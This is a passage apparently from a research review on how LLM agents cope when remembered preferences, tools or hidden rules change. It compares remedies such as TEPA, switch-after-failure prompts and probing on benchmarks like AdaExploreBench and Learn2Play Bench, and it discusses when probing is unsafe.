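In a separate test with changing user preferences, a version of TEPA that tried out new records before using them succeeded in 87.2% of tasks after the preferences were fully reversed, compared with 13.8% for a memory that kept everything and 83.7% for no memory. Over the whole test, TEPA wasn't reliably better than no memory. Revoking stale preferences prevented the harm they caused but added little other benefit.

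### Telling the agent to switch

A much simpler remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt. In the test where groups of scheduling tools stopped working, Ye told agents to reuse the tool that had worked most recently and to switch to another group after a failure. The last two columns show how often an agent made no calls to the new working group when it had never used that group successfully before.

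| Model | Set-shifting accuracy, normal prompt | With the instruction | Missed the new group, normal prompt | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 18% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 | 36% | 0% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 34% | 44% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 | 61% | 52% |

The instruction helped the two stronger models a great deal and barely changed the other two. GPT-5.5 already completed most tasks without it, so much of its gain came from no longer calling broken tools alongside the working ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's gain matters more in practice because it had often missed the working group of tools.

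The instruction relies on a clear sign of failure. A broken tool in Ye's test returned a failure message, but a swapped goal still earns half a point and a one-minute meeting still returns an "accepted" message. In those two cases, an agent could follow the instruction perfectly and never switch.

Random losses cause the opposite problem. In the planet game, an agent that switched after every loss would leave the better planet a fifth of the time. While nothing changed, it would win 68% of trials, compared with 80% if it stayed with the better planet. A better instruction would be to compare the recent average with older records, but Ye didn't test one.

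### Whether agents probe without being told

An agent could also decide to test its memory. AdaExploreBench makes this easy because each test shows the reward for all four actions and doesn't affect the agent's score. Yet Wang and colleagues found that, after the hidden rule changed, four of the eight models repeated about one earlier test or fewer on average. GPT-6 Luna averaged 0.73 and Gemma-4-12B averaged 0.13.

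In the first batch of cases after the rule change, scores fell by an average of 27 points for the six models that had learned something about the original rule. In the last two batches, these models still scored 7 to 19 points below their earlier level.

More probing didn't solve the problem. When Wang and colleagues required a minimum number of tests, the average number of different tests rose from 34 to 54, but the score fell by 2 points. The starting figure of 34 matches the average for the eight models excluding GPT-6 Sol and Gemini-3.8-Flash, so the comparison apparently leaves out these two, which performed best.

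In another condition, agents could still see their completed cases and the rewards for them, which raised the average score by 9.4 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that agents are better at learning from useful evidence than at choosing tests that produce it. They didn't measure the quality of the tests directly, so this remains an inference. Qwen3.8-27B did worse with the extra evidence and ran far fewer tests of its own, which suggests that old cases can mislead an agent that no longer checks them.

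Repeating an old test is a sensible way to look for a change, because any difference in the result must come from the new rule. For most models, runs with more repeated tests also had more accurate descriptions of what had changed. But in 36% of the runs that Wang and colleagues could compare, the agent described the rule exactly the same way before and after the change.

Agents were also worse at noticing that a known factor's effect had reversed than that one factor had replaced another. They identified only the replacement in 17.7% of runs and only the reversal in 4.1%. To recognise a reversal, an agent has to know the direction of the effect both before and after the change, so it has more chances to make a mistake.

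Agents can stop exploring too early even when the rules never change. In *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had agents play 20 new text games with hidden and often counterintuitive rules. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to a promotion, but hard work doesn't. The agents played each game five or ten times and could use what they had learned in earlier attempts.

Weaker models sometimes repeated an action that had stopped working. Agents also tended to settle for a strategy that partly worked instead of testing alternatives. The best human players reached higher top scores than any agent, tried more varied strategies and repeated themselves less.

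In a game about combining ingredients to make gems, Li and colleagues saw an agent create its own version of the deadlock. After one combination failed, a method that rewrites the agent's prompt added a rule to avoid many other combinations, including one that would have worked. Following the rule kept the agent from finding that combination.

Keeping complete records may make such mistakes easier to correct. With the model Kimi K3, adding the full history of earlier attempts to the prompt gave better results than four methods that turned experience into lessons, workflows or new prompts. The result was less clear with Claude Opus 5, where some of those methods scored higher. The full history is more useful in games with fixed rules than it would be after a drift, when part of it is false.

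### Which signal each remedy needs

Each remedy needs some sign that a record has become false. The last column gives a case where that sign is missing or misleading.

| Remedy | What the agent must observe | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| GLOVE with repetition | An outcome that contradicts its records, including the reward if the drift is hidden | The agent can't return to the same situation |
| GLOVE without repetition | The same contradiction, then more evidence later | The situation rarely comes up again |
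| Keeping only recent outcomes | A new outcome for the same action | The agent avoids the action |
| Deletion by usefulness | The quality of each result the record led to | The agent gets no feedback on its results |
| TEPA | Success or failure, and a key that links old and new evidence | The agent can't tell which records concern the same thing |
| Instruction to switch after a failure | A recognisable failure | The old action still appears to succeed |

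When drift is hidden, all of these methods need feedback on the reward or the final result. A calendar agent can get this feedback by reading back what the service stored.

### When probing is unsafe

Reading back a stored meeting is a mild form of probing, since it doesn't change anything. GLOVE's standard method repeats the action itself. In a simulated shop, 151 probes use only computing time, but repeating a real purchase could mean paying for the same item several times, and repeating a real invitation could send a colleague the same email many times.

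Yin and Du acknowledge that probes can trigger unwanted actions. They recommend human approval for irreversible actions and fixed safety rules that learned experience can't override. The version of GLOVE that waits for natural evidence avoids deliberate repetition but may leave the agent's memory incomplete for a long time.

Noise makes the problem worse, because the agent may then need dozens or hundreds of risky repetitions instead of one.

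Warnings are the hardest records to test. To escape the deadlock on the lake, an agent has to step onto a tile that was a hole the last time it tried. If the warning is still true, a simulated character loses one round, but a robot that tests a warning about a staircase could be destroyed. The robot needs evidence it can collect without taking that risk, such as a camera image, a trial in a simulator, or a report from a person who has checked.
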